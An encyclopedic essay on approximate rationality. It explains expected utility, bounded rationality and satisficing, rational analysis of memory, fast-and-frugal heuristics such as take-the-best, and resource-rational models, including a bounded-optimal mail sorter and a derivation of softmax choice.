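# Approximate rationality: the case for and against treating bounded agents as rational

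## What approximate rationality means

Approximate rationality is the study of how far, and in what sense, limited thinkers such as humans are rational. It draws on decision theory, the mathematical theory of how an agent ought to choose, and on psychology, which studies how people actually choose. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz named the area in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, but economists, psychologists and computer scientists had worked in it under other names since the 1950s. For example, an economist may model a shopper as making the best choice she can in ten minutes, and a psychologist may ask whether a common mistake might be a sensible shortcut.

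### Choosing under uncertainty

A small decision from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is enough to introduce the theory. A walker is about to set out and can take her umbrella or leave it at home. Her confidence that it will rain is 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a *credence*. She would most like to stay dry with her hands free, would settle for staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and would least like a soaking. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, and hers are 10, 5 and 0. To find the *expected utility* of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the credence that the act will lead to it, and add up the results:

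- taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- leaving it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so she should take the umbrella.

Utilities represent how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as the order of her preferences. If the walker's credence and ranking stay the same but her utilities are 8, 4 and 2, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so she should leave it at home. She now minds carrying it more, relative to getting wet. Decision theorists measure this with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a method of finding the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent considers exactly as good as the middle one. That gamble has a one-half chance of the best outcome under the walker's first set of utilities and a one-third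 chance under the second. Leaving the umbrella at home is also a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with a 0.4 chance of the best. That chance is too low to justify leaving it in the first case, but high enough in the second.

Credences are *coherent* when they obey the axioms of probability, which require, for instance, that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. Incoherent credences can produce the wrong expected value. If the walker had a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the expected value of taking the umbrella would come out as 0.6 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 6, even though taking it guarantees her an outcome worth 5.

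Preferences can also be inconsistent. Suppose a traveller would swap a holiday in Amsterdam for one in Bangkok, and Bangkok for Cardiff, yet would pay to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. After three trades she has her original holiday and less money, and the cycle can repeat. This "money pump" is a well-known argument that preferences ought to be *transitive*, meaning that anyone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and Cardiff to Bangkok ought to prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. The standard theory also requires an agent to be able to compare any two options. Many philosophers doubt this because they think rationality governs the judgements people make but does not require them to have a judgement about everything.

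A further condition is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). In Aronowitz's formulation, an agent who prefers A to B when the menu holds only those two does not prefer B to A in any larger menu that holds both. Her example of a violation is a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner then notices that the restaurant also serves Lanzhou noodles, which she has always thought less tasty than the Xi'an kind, and she starts to prefer the Xi'an noodles to the eggplant. Psychologists have documented this pattern in many experiments and call an option like the Lanzhou noodles a decoy. Someone who gave every dish a fixed value and picked the highest could not behave like this.

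Still, the diner may not have violated IIA, because IIA is about preferences, and people sometimes order against their own. Whether a choice violates IIA also depends on how one describes the options. Suppose a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. She will choose a small slice over a medium one, and the medium over the small once a large slice is added. She violates IIA if the options are simply slices, but not if "the medium slice" and "the medium slice when it is the largest on the plate" are different options. However, a theorist who may divide options as finely as she likes can explain away any apparent inconsistency, and the axioms then rule out very little. Johanna Thoma describes the same worry about transitivity in *Decision Theory*.

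### What "rational" can mean

An *ideal agent* has coherent credences, consistent preferences and unlimited computing power, and it always maximises expected utility. A *normative* question is about how an agent ought to think or choose, and a *descriptive* question is about how it actually does. Philosophers mostly treat expected utility theory as an account of how people should decide, while classical economists often used it to predict what people would do. Those predictions fail in many real situations, but that does not settle how people ought to choose.

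A standard for judging choices is also different from advice on how to make them. As Thoma points out, expected utility might be the right measure of a choice but a bad method for making one, if most people calculate badly and do better with a rule of thumb.

Even the normative question is ambiguous, because philosophers use "rational" in several senses. Some mean *structural* rationality, which is coherence among an agent's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bicycle now to do so, yet does not intend to get on it. She is irrational in this sense whether or not she has good reason to shop. Others mean *substantive* rationality, which is responsiveness to reasons. A man who bets his life savings on a horse race may have beliefs and desires that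 fit together perfectly, but he is still irrational in this second sense if he has no good reason to make the bet.

A more permissive conception, which the philosopher Thomas Icard calls "thin" in *Resource Rationality* (2023), defines rationality in terms of success. On this conception, an agent is rational to the extent that it acts and deliberates in the way that best leads to what is good for it. The theorist may supply the utilities, so an engineer can assess a stormwater system's controller, and a biologist can assess an animal by its reproductive success, without assuming that the controller or the animal has a view about what is good.

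The verdicts can differ on a single case. Suppose the walker got her credence of 0.6 from tea leaves. Her attitudes are coherent, but she has no real evidence, and if she lives somewhere wet, she will usually arrive dry.

### Why real agents fall short

The probability axioms give every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Icard takes an example from the statistician I. J. Good, in which someone bets on the millionth digit of pi. The digit is 5, counting the initial 3 as the first. Since this follows from the definition of pi, an ideal agent is certain of it and would stake any sum on 5. A person who has not done the calculation and gives each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1 seems sensible, but is incoherent because those credences violate the axioms.

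She could work the digit out, but that would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize, as the statistician Leonard Savage remarked in a 1967 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Savage wondered whether one could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox but admitted that he could not prove it.

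Chess raises the same difficulty for action. From the first move, either one player has a strategy that wins against any reply, or each player has one that secures at least a draw. (Icard writes that one of the two has a winning strategy, which overlooks the draw.) The rules determine the best strategy, and a player who knows them and wants to win has, in one clear sense, every reason to follow it. But to find it by exhaustive search, she would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

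Even the advice to avoid inconsistent beliefs is impossible to follow fully. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* recounts an argument by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who considered a person with only 140 logically independent beliefs. A table of every combination of true and false for those beliefs has 2<sup>140</sup> rows, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup>. An extremely fast computer would need 20 billion years to go through it.

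The ideal may still be the right standard even if nobody meets it. Physicists learn a lot from models without friction, and one person can come closer to the ideal than another. One objection is the principle that "ought implies can", which holds that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

### From bounded to approximate rationality

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed a definition of rational choice that accounts for the agent's limits. Economists of the time worked with an "economic man" who knows a great deal about his circumstances, has a stable ranking of outcomes, and can calculate which option will lead to the best outcome he can reach. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex.

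Simon's main substitute was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and stop at the first satisfactory option, a procedure now known as *satisficing*. Someone selling a house settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer above it. Simon answered the objection that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000 partly by noting that offers often come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before she sees the next. To set the acceptable price, or "aspiration level", optimally, she would need virtually complete information about the probabilities of later offers. Simon's seller instead starts high, then raises the price when good offers come easily and lowers it when they do not.

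Simon also tried the idea on two positions from the middle of a chess game. He estimated that there were about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he cut the number of continuations he had to examine to fewer than 100. He thought models of this kind had both normative and descriptive value.

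Simon had to rely largely on common experience for his account of how people choose. Experimenters supplied much more evidence from the mid-1960s onwards, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did some of the most influential work in the 1970s. They found that people judge a prospect by the gain or loss it would bring from some reference point, whereas expected utility theorists look at how well off the person would end up. They also found that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. In 1992 they estimated that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2024 meta-analysis confirmed the effect but found a smaller mean ratio of 1.97. People also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. In an imaginary game of Russian roulette, for example, they will pay more to reduce the number of bullets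 from one to zero than from four to three.

Dozens of studies followed this pattern, and Icard concludes that people break virtually every classical principle of reasoning and choice in at least some context. This could mean that people are irrational, or that the classical principles are the wrong standard for agents with limited time and memory.

The phrase "bounded rationality" is ambiguous because it has been used for both reactions. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) notes that the phrase does not occur in Simon's 1955 paper and first appears in his work in 1957. Icard distinguishes two readings of it. Some researchers treat rationality as a matter of degree and study how far people fall short of a single ideal. Others treat bounded rationality as a kind of rationality in its own right, with a standard that takes limited resources into account. The person who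 neither computes the millionth digit of pi nor bets on it fails by the single ideal, but she may have done exactly what she should if the right standard includes the time and effort that computing takes.

Aronowitz avoids the older phrase because she wants a label broad enough to include work on how people fail to be fully rational. (Simon had written of "approximate" rationality in his conclusion, putting the adjective in quotation marks.) She defines approximate rationality as the attempt to combine descriptive psychological work on how people function with normative work on what rational functioning is. Each has to inform the other, and the result has to be in some sense one theory.

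One of her illustrations is the psychologist Dedre Gentner's work on analogy, which drew on laboratory studies and the history of science, including Kepler's analogy between light and the "motive power" in his astronomy. The more often analogy turns up in real discoveries, the stronger the case that it is a rational way of finding new theories. Evidence that it is rational also supports the claim that scientists used it to make their discoveries. An ideal agent would not need analogy, since it could construct every possible hypothesis without help.

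Whether such a combination is a good idea is disputed. Aronowitz suggests that it may be essential even to inquiries that seem purely normative or purely descriptive, though she also raises the problem of how to decide which parts of a limited agent are its beliefs and preferences. Critics argue that the combination corrupts both kinds of inquiry, because a norm loses its authority when theorists adjust it to human habits, and psychologists who set out to find rational behaviour are too likely to find it.

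## Choosing what to take from theory and what from observation

When a theorist combines norms with observations, the starting point determines what the rest of the model has to supply. Some theorists start with a goal and an environment and work out the best way to pursue the goal there. Others start with a simple rule that people seem to follow and find out where it succeeds, or with a successful practice, such as scientific discovery, and ask what makes it good. A theorist can also start with the ideal agent and take away computing power or add noise.

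### Starting from a goal and an environment

The psychologist John Anderson introduced *rational analysis* in 1990 as a way of predicting how people think from the problems they have to solve. As he sets it out in *Rational Analysis* (2025), it has six steps:

1. Specify precisely the goals of the cognitive system, such as memory or vision.
2. Build a formal model of the environment in which the system works.
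3. Make as few assumptions as possible about its computational limits.
4. Derive the behaviour that would be optimal, given the first three steps.
5. Compare the predictions with the experimental evidence.
6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the model and repeat.

The theorist applies norms mainly at step 4, using probability theory and expected utility to find the optimum. The theorist uses observations at steps 2 and 5.

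Anderson developed the method most fully for memory. Forgetting makes sense because nobody could keep a lifetime of memories equally easy to recall, so it is better to favour the ones most likely to be useful. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, give the example of a reader who will probably need a fact about Iraq for the next sentence if she learned it one sentence ago, but probably not if she last read about Iraq several days ago.

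The goal here is to retrieve relevant information efficiently. The relevant feature of the environment is the *need probability*, p, the probability that the person will need a particular memory now. Anderson's only assumption about computational limits was that people search memories one at a time, at a fixed cost C each. If finding the right memory is worth G, the optimal policy is to search in descending order of need probability and stop once pG falls below C. If G is 100 and C is 2, for instance, the search should stop once p falls below 0.02.

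The hard part is estimating p, and for this Anderson and his colleague R. Milson adapted a model of library loans. If a book's popularity never changes, a librarian can estimate how often readers will borrow it as (n + v)/(t + b), where n is the number of past loans, t is the time the library has had the book, and v and b reflect what is typical of the whole collection. The estimate for a new book is close to the average, and the book's own record counts for more as time passes. When the model allows popularity to fade, need probability falls as a power function of the time since the last use.

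On a power curve, a person loses the same fraction of what she still remembers every time the delay doubles, so forgetting keeps slowing down, whereas on an exponential curve, like that of radioactive decay, she would lose the same fraction every day. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus collected the classic data in the 1880s by learning lists of nonsense syllables and measuring how much effort he saved when he relearned them later. The percentage he saved fits the power function 47.56 × T<sup>−0.126</sup>, where T is the delay in hours. The function gives savings of about 32 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after 31 days.

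This would be the right way to forget if actual demands on memory followed the same pattern. To find out, Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), examined three records of such demands: 730 days of *New York Times* headlines, a collection of things people had said to children, and the e-mail Anderson had received over nearly five years. They reasoned that someone who sees "Qaddafi" in a headline has to remember who he is to decide whether to read the article. Similarly, a child who hears a word has to recall its meaning, and someone who gets an e-mail has to recall something about its sender.

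Anderson and Schooler took windows of 100 days and checked which items turned up on day 101. (For the speech to children, they counted utterances instead of days.) "Reagan", for example, appeared in the headlines on 52 of the 100 days in one window. They pooled all the words that had appeared on 52 days to estimate how likely such a word was to appear the next day.

In the headlines, that probability equalled the proportion of past days on which the word had appeared. It was 0.76 times the past proportion for speech to children and 0.9 times for e-mail. The effect of delay also matched the prediction. In all three records, the odds that an item would appear fell as a power function of the time since it last appeared, with exponents of 0.73, 0.77 and 0.83. Exponential curves did not fit. An exponent of 0.73 means that the odds fall by about 40 per cent each time the gap doubles.

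The records also reproduced the *spacing effect*, a more puzzling result. People who study something twice remember it better on an early test if the two sessions were close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions were far apart. Anderson and Schooler found the same pattern in items that had appeared exactly twice in a window of time. If the second appearance was recent, the item was more likely to return when the two appearances had been close together. If the second appearance was long ago, the item was more likely to return when they had been far apart. This makes sense for news, where a name that appears twice in one week and then vanishes probably belonged to a story that is over.

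The curves match in shape but not in steepness. Ebbinghaus's exponent was 0.126, far smaller than any of the three from the environment. Anderson and Schooler argued that if need odds follow a power function, recall should too, but that the exponents could differ. That is reasonable, but because the theory doesn't predict the rate of forgetting, the study is a weaker test of it.

Anderson and Schooler also acknowledged that the resemblance might be a coincidence, although they believed memory has this form because the environment does. An experiment by R. B. Anderson (a different Anderson) and colleagues supports them. Participants memorised strings of digits and held them for 1 to 16 seconds, while the experimenters varied how likely a test was at each delay. The forgetting curves shifted towards the new probabilities but didn't match them exactly. However, psychologists still disagreed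 about the power law itself when Chater and Oaksford wrote, because averaging individual curves that are not power functions can produce a curve that looks like one.

Later work revised the model, as step 6 requires. The original theory treated the time since an item's last use and the current context as independent influences on need. *Recency and Context*, a follow-up from the same project, reported four experiments whose results did not fit that assumption. In another test, Schooler found that elapsed time mattered more, relative to context, than it would in an optimal memory, and he attributed the difference to retrieval mechanisms. That moves some of the explanation from step 2 to step 3. As Anderson notes, the early records were too small for quantitative predictions, and more recent work with large collections of Twitter messages and Reddit comments led to precise predictions and changes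 in the model.

### Which norm defines the optimum

The goal in the memory study is hardly controversial, but in other cases researchers disagree about what people should be trying to do. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 2 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other. The logical answer is the A and the 7, because only those cards could reveal an A without a 2. As few as 4 per cent of people give this answer. About 46 per cent choose the A and the 2, and another 33 per cent choose the A alone.

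Chater and Oaksford instead judge these choices by how much they reduce uncertainty about the rule. They assume that people treat the properties in a rule as rare, since most properties are. Suppose the rule is that a saucepan clangs if it falls. Someone who hears a clang from the next room can learn something by going to look. If she hears nothing, she could still find a saucepan that fell silently, but saucepans seldom fall, so she would almost certainly learn nothing by looking. By this standard, the A is the most informative card, followed by the 2, the 7 and the K, which is close to what people choose.

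Chater and Oaksford's norm made a new prediction, that people would choose differently when the properties were not rare, and experiments confirmed it. The logical norm gives no reason to expect this difference. The result is their best answer to the suspicion that they picked their norm because it makes people look good.

### Starting from a simple rule

A theorist can also leave the optimum aside, write down a rule simple enough for people to use, and see how well it does. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a rule *ecologically rational* if it exploits the way information is structured in the environment where someone uses it. Their best-known example is *take-the-best*, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A person who does not know the answer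 proceeds as follows:

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess. If you recognise both, go on.
2. Recall the most reliable cue you have not yet tried, such as whether each city has a football team in the top division.
3. If one city has the feature and the other does not, or you do not know whether it does, choose the first city and stop.
4. Otherwise, return to step 2. If you run out of cues, guess.

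A cue's *validity* is how often it correctly indicates the larger city when it distinguishes between the two. The football cue is right 87 per cent of the time. The national capital cue is always right, but it distinguishes the cities in only 2 per cent of pairs, because one of them has to be Berlin.

Take-the-best ignores everything after the first feature that separates the cities, and this can change the answer. Suppose someone recognises two cities, A and B. A has the best feature and lacks the third, and she knows nothing else about it. B has the second and third but lacks the best and the fourth. Take-the-best selects A. If she instead counts the features she knows each city has, including being recognisable, B wins by three to two. With illustrative validities of 0.8 for recognition and 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the first four features, weighting each feature by its validity gives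 B 2.3 points and A 1.7. But if she also subtracts the validities of the features each city lacks, A wins by 1.0 to 0.8. All these methods look sensible, so one has to test them on real cities to find out which works best.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best using nine cues and the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people who recognised from none to all of the cities and who knew between 0 and 100 per cent of the facts about those they recognised. Each combination had 500 simulated people, and each person answered all 3,403 possible questions. They compared take-the-best with four methods of adding up cues and with multiple regression, a standard statistical technique that weights every cue and allows for overlap between them. Take-the-best matched or beat all five in speed and accuracy, even though the others used more information.

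The highest score for take-the-best was about 77 per cent, and the people who achieved it did not know the most. The reason is easiest to see for people who know nothing about the cities except which names they recognise. Gigerenzer and Goldstein had found that University of Chicago undergraduates recognised the larger city in about 80 per cent of the pairs where they recognised only one, and they built this figure into the simulation. Someone who recognises half the cities can use recognition for about half the questions and has to guess the rest, so she scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Someone who recognises all 83 names has to guess every time and scores 0.5.

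This *less-is-more effect* depends on the 80 per cent figure. If the recognised city were larger only 55 per cent of the time, a person who recognised half of the cities would score 52.5 per cent. A person who also knows some facts can benefit from ignorance only if recognition is a better guide than those facts. The effect does seem to occur outside the simulation. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that American students were slightly more accurate about German cities than about American ones, and German students showed the reverse pattern. In another experiment, the recognition step predicted between 90 and 100 per cent of each participant's choices, even after participants had learned facts that pointed the other way.

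Researchers later extended the comparison between take-the-best and regression to house prices, professors' salaries, homelessness in American cities and the sleep of 35 species of mammal, and take-the-best again did well. In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) then tested it against stronger methods from psychology and artificial intelligence, including neural networks, decision trees and models that compare each new case with remembered ones. Take-the-best still performed impressively, but not noticeably better than the others. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people use it, because several very different procedures are about as accurate.

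### Who justifies the standard of success

Gigerenzer and Goldstein concluded that a mind can succeed in the real world without satisfying the classical norms. Take-the-best certainly breaks some of them. For example, no number of lesser cues can outweigh the best one, which violates the axiom that a large enough amount of one good can always make up for a lack of another. (Decision theorists can still describe such a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do so with a generalised kind of expected value that drops this axiom.)

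But Gigerenzer and Goldstein scored the rules by how many correct answers they gave and how quickly, and this standard is also a norm. A theorist who uses it has to explain why people should care about accuracy and how much of it they should give up for speed. The theorist also has to defend the choice of environment. Aronowitz points out that a theorist might require success in every environment compatible with our evidence, or only in the kind we usually encounter.

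Chater and colleagues make the related objection that even if take-the-best succeeds, we still need probability theory to explain why it does. On their view, rational norms can describe good behaviour without being part of the thinking that produces it. Similarly, we need aerodynamics to understand how a bird's wings keep it in the air, though the bird knows nothing about aerodynamics. This seems right, but it leaves open the question of justification, because probability theory may explain why a rule is accurate without showing that accuracy is the right thing to want.

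A defender of ecological rationality could reply that the verdict is only conditional, as it is on Icard's thin conception: this is the best the agent can do, given its limits and a particular standard of success. In the city quiz the standard needs little defence, since anyone who plays wants to answer correctly.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein mention a harder decision, in which an emergency room doctor has to choose whether to treat an 80-year-old heart attack victim or a 16-year-old car accident victim first. Even if she has a simple rule that usually identifies the patient in greater danger, she still has to decide whether the number of years each patient might live matters too. Some mistakes may also be more serious than others, which a count of correct answers would not show.

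The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks ecological rationality can do without norms. It does not refute the more modest claim that success in an environment is a better standard than coherence or the use of all available information. Settling that claim would require working out what coherence is good for, which we cannot learn from how well a rule performs on German cities.

### Starting from successful practice

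Both rational analysis and the study of simple rules need a well-defined problem. A scientist trying to invent a new theory lacks one, because she cannot list the possible theories in advance and compare them. Gentner's work on analogy starts instead from people who succeeded in inventing one.

According to Gentner's *structure-mapping theory*, a thinker uses the pattern of relations in a familiar domain to form a hypothesis about an unfamiliar one, then adjusts the comparison as she learns more about both. Kepler wanted to know how the Sun could move the planets across empty space. Sunlight also crosses empty space and weakens with distance, and planets further from the Sun move more slowly, so he could suppose that a "motive power" spreads out from the Sun as light does. The comparison is imperfect, since a planet does not stop when another body blocks its sunlight, but Kepler could keep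 the useful part of the analogy and drop the rest.

The norm here is to search for new theories by building them from the structure of old ones, because trying every possibility is hopeless. Aronowitz points out that researchers have since extended Gentner's theory to artificial systems that are not meant to imitate human reasoning. That is a good sign for the norm, because there would be little reason to expect a mere human habit to help a machine.

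The weakness of this approach is that historians write mostly about discoveries. Kepler also tried to explain the spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids between their orbits, and that comparison of structures failed. If scientists used analogy in nine out of ten discoveries but also in nine out of ten failures, we could learn nothing about its value from how often it appears among the discoveries. To support the norm, we would have to compare how often analogy works with how often other methods do, which is much easier in a laboratory than in the history of astronomy.

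### Choosing between them

The remaining approach starts from the ideal agent and makes it less than ideal. Examples are *resource rationality*, which accounts for the limits of thinking and the resources it uses, and models of *softmax* choice, in which an agent usually but not always picks the better option.

| Starting point | From norms | From data | Left free | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
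| Goal and environment | The optimal behaviour for the goal | Statistics of the environment | The goal and the costs that count | People behave as the optimum predicts |
| Simple rule | A measure such as accuracy or speed | Cues in the environment and rules people use | The environment and the rival rules | The rule does well with little information, and people use it |
| Successful practice | An idea of what counts as a good result | Histories and laboratory studies | Which cases to include | The method beats alternatives, including in new settings |
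| Ideal agent | Coherence and expected utility | Measured limits and noise | Which limits to include | The model explains both good choices and errors |

Rational analysis works best when the goal is clear and the theorist can measure the environment separately from the behaviour she wants to explain. Anderson and Schooler's work met both conditions. Without such measurements, a critic can object that the theorist has invented an environment to fit the data, and Anderson concedes that most rational analyses lack hard evidence about the environment.

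The optimum can also be a poor guide to behavior when a problem has several good solutions. Chater and Oaksford use the example of a salesman who wants the shortest route through a set of towns. Some routes are almost as short as the best one but visit the towns in a completely different order. A salesman who follows one of them is doing nearly as well as possible, but the optimum doesn't help predict where he will go next. A theorist would do better to start with a simple rule, such as going to the nearest unvisited town. Starting with a rule is also better when nobody knows how to compute the optimum.

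Successful practice is the natural place to start when nobody can list the options, as in Kepler's case. Starting from the ideal agent makes most sense when there are good independent measurements of the real agent's limits, such as how much a person can remember or how precisely she can see. Without such measurements, the theorist can explain almost any mistake by adding another limit.

Researchers can also use one approach to check another. For instance, in 1994 Craig McKenzie compared simple rules for combining evidence about causes with the optimal solution and found that the rules came very close to it. Psychologists had thought that people reason badly about causes because they rely on these rules.

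## Working out the best an agent can do within its limits

A theorist who starts from the ideal agent and adds limits has to work out what the best behaviour is once the limits are in place. The usual method is to compare *programs*, meaning procedures that take in observations and produce actions. Icard gives each program π the value

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

where U(π) is how well the program does at the task on average and C(π) is the cost of running it. An agent is resource rational to the extent that its program has a high value compared with the others it could run.

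Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, give the example of a quiz in which a player hears a whole number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns her $1,000, a wrong one loses her $1,000, and she can pass for $1. Suppose the quizmaster picks long numbers at random, and she is considering three programs:

- Always pass. This earns $1 and costs nothing, so V = 1.
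- Work out the answer in full every time. This earns $1,000, but if the work takes $400 worth of her time, V = 600.
- Check whether the number divides by 2, 3, 5 or 7. If it does, say "not prime", and otherwise pass. About 77 per cent of numbers divide by one of the four, so this earns about $772 on average. If the check costs $5, V is about 767.

The third program is the best, although it often passes on questions that an ideal agent would answer.

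This ranking depends on the range of numbers she might hear. If the quizmaster always asks about 1,000,003, which is prime, the best program says "prime" at once, but that doesn't help a player who doesn't know the number is prime. Halpern and colleagues deal with this by giving the player credences about what each program will answer and how long it will take, which means she has to give some credence to mathematically impossible states of the world. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), allow for averaging a program's performance over a set of environments. Either way, the theorist has to decide which cases count before "the best the agent can do" has a definite meaning.

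### Pricing thought or limiting it

A theorist can account for the agent's limits in two ways. One is to assign a penalty to each operation, such as a second of thought or a search of memory, and subtract the total from the program's performance. The other is to exclude every program the agent could not run and compare the rest by performance alone, so that V = U. Halpern and colleagues trace both methods to game theory, where Rubinstein penalized players for complicated strategies and Neyman limited the complexity of strategies without penalizing it.

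Icard illustrates exclusion with a puzzle by Piccione and Rubinstein. A driver sets off home from a concert, late at night. The first turning leads to a swamp, which is worth 0 to her, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If she takes neither, she ends up at a hotel, which is worth 1. She is so tired that she cannot tell which turning she has reached, so the theorist excludes every program that treats the two differently. If she always turns she gets 0, and if she never turns she gets 1. But suppose she turns with probability p each time. She then gets home with probability (1 − p)p and reaches the hotel with probability (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>, so her expected utility is

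4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)<sup>2</sup> = 1 + 2p − 3p<sup>2</sup>

The expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when p is one-third. The tired driver therefore does best by choosing at random, which an ideal agent with a working memory would have no reason to do.

Halpern and colleagues explain why first impressions matter so much by taking into account the effort of processing information. Suppose someone has to guess a hidden fact from a series of clues, and each clue takes some effort to absorb. After a while, the next clue is unlikely to improve her guess enough to justify the effort, so she stops paying attention. She ends up relying on the early clues, even if the later ones point the other way.

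Icard puts a price on time and energy because they have so many other uses. The cost of a minute's thought is the value of whatever else the agent could have done with that minute. If the theorist could list all the alternatives, she could compare complete ways of dividing up the agent's resources and would not need a separate price. Since she usually can't, she assumes that the cost is proportional to the amount used, and she often estimates the rate from the data. The rate must be the same for every program, which makes it harder for her to explain away a failed prediction.

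The two methods can lead to different predictions when the stakes rise. An agent with a fixed limit cannot think any more than it already does, whereas an agent that weighs the benefit of thinking against a penalty for it will think more. Icard reports that people's choices become less random when more is at stake. This suggests that a penalty is the better model for those choices, though a fixed limit still makes sense for something like the driver's memory.

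### A machine that sorts letters

Russell and Subramanian call a program *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in its environment. Their main example is a machine that sorts letters into bins by reading their handwritten postcodes. It has several neural networks for reading the codes, and the more accurate ones are slower. The machine can run several in a row, and it acts on the output of the most accurate one that has finished.

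Suppose a fast network takes 1 second and reads 60 per cent of postcodes correctly, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and reads 90 per cent. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and any other letter is worth 0. The best program then depends on the kind of time pressure:

| Time pressure | Fast only | Slow only | Fast, then slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after exactly 4 seconds | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
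| Deadline after exactly 5 seconds | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| No deadline, each second costs 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| No deadline, each second costs 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Deadline at a random time from 0 to 10 seconds | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

In the last row, the machine gets a signal when the next letter is about to arrive and has to act at once. If it runs both networks, there is a 10 per cent chance that neither will have finished, a 50 per cent chance that only the fast one will have, and a 40 per cent chance that both will have. The value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66.

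Russell and Subramanian prove that the same pattern holds in general. With a known deadline, the machine should run the most accurate network that can finish in time. If each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, it should run the network with the highest accuracy after subtracting that loss. Running several networks can be worthwhile only when the deadline is uncertain, and at least one best sequence then runs them from least to most accurate.

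They also simulated a sorter with 40 networks. It worked best when about six letters arrived per minute, and at that rate the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence also handled less regular arrivals better.

Forty networks allow about a trillion different sequences, even if the machine always runs them in order of accuracy. But for several common kinds of deadline, Russell and Subramanian found a method whose running time grows only with the square of the number of networks. The best program for the mail sorter is therefore easy to find, unlike the best programs for many other problems.

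### Why the best choice can be random

A mail sorter's costs are easy to measure in seconds, but often nobody knows which operations a mind performs. Some theorists use a more abstract cost, which is how far the agent has to move from what it would have done without thinking. Let δ(a) be the probability that the agent would choose option a by default, and π(a) the probability that it chooses a after deliberating. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two is

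D(π‖δ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/δ(a)]

where the sum runs over all the options. It is zero if deliberation changes nothing. If the agent starts with two equally likely options and becomes certain to choose one of them, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. This is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question.

The agent's problem is to choose π to maximise

V(π) = Σ π(a)EU(a) − (1/β)D(π‖δ)

where EU(a) is the expected utility of option a, and a higher β means that thought is cheaper. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the solution uses a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint:

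1. Set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero: EU(a) − (1/β)(ln[π(a)/δ(a)] + 1) − λ = 0.
2. Rearrange: ln[π(a)/δ(a)] = βEU(a) − (1 + βλ).
3. Take exponentials of both sides: π(a) = δ(a)e<sup>βEU(a)</sup> × e<sup>−(1 + βλ)</sup>.
4. The last factor is the same for every option, so it must be whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Therefore π(a) = δ(a)e<sup>βEU(a)</sup> / Σ δ(b)e<sup>βEU(b)</sup>, where the sum runs over every option b.

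This is a maximum because the divergence is a convex function of π. If the default is uniform, δ cancels out, leaving the softmax rule, under which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its expected utility.

Suppose there are two options worth 1 and 0, the default is a coin flip, and β is 2. The softmax rule selects the better option with probability e<sup>2</sup>/(e<sup>2</sup> + 1), or about 0.88. It comes out ahead of both obvious alternatives:

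| Policy | Expected utility | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Softmax | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Always choose the better option | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

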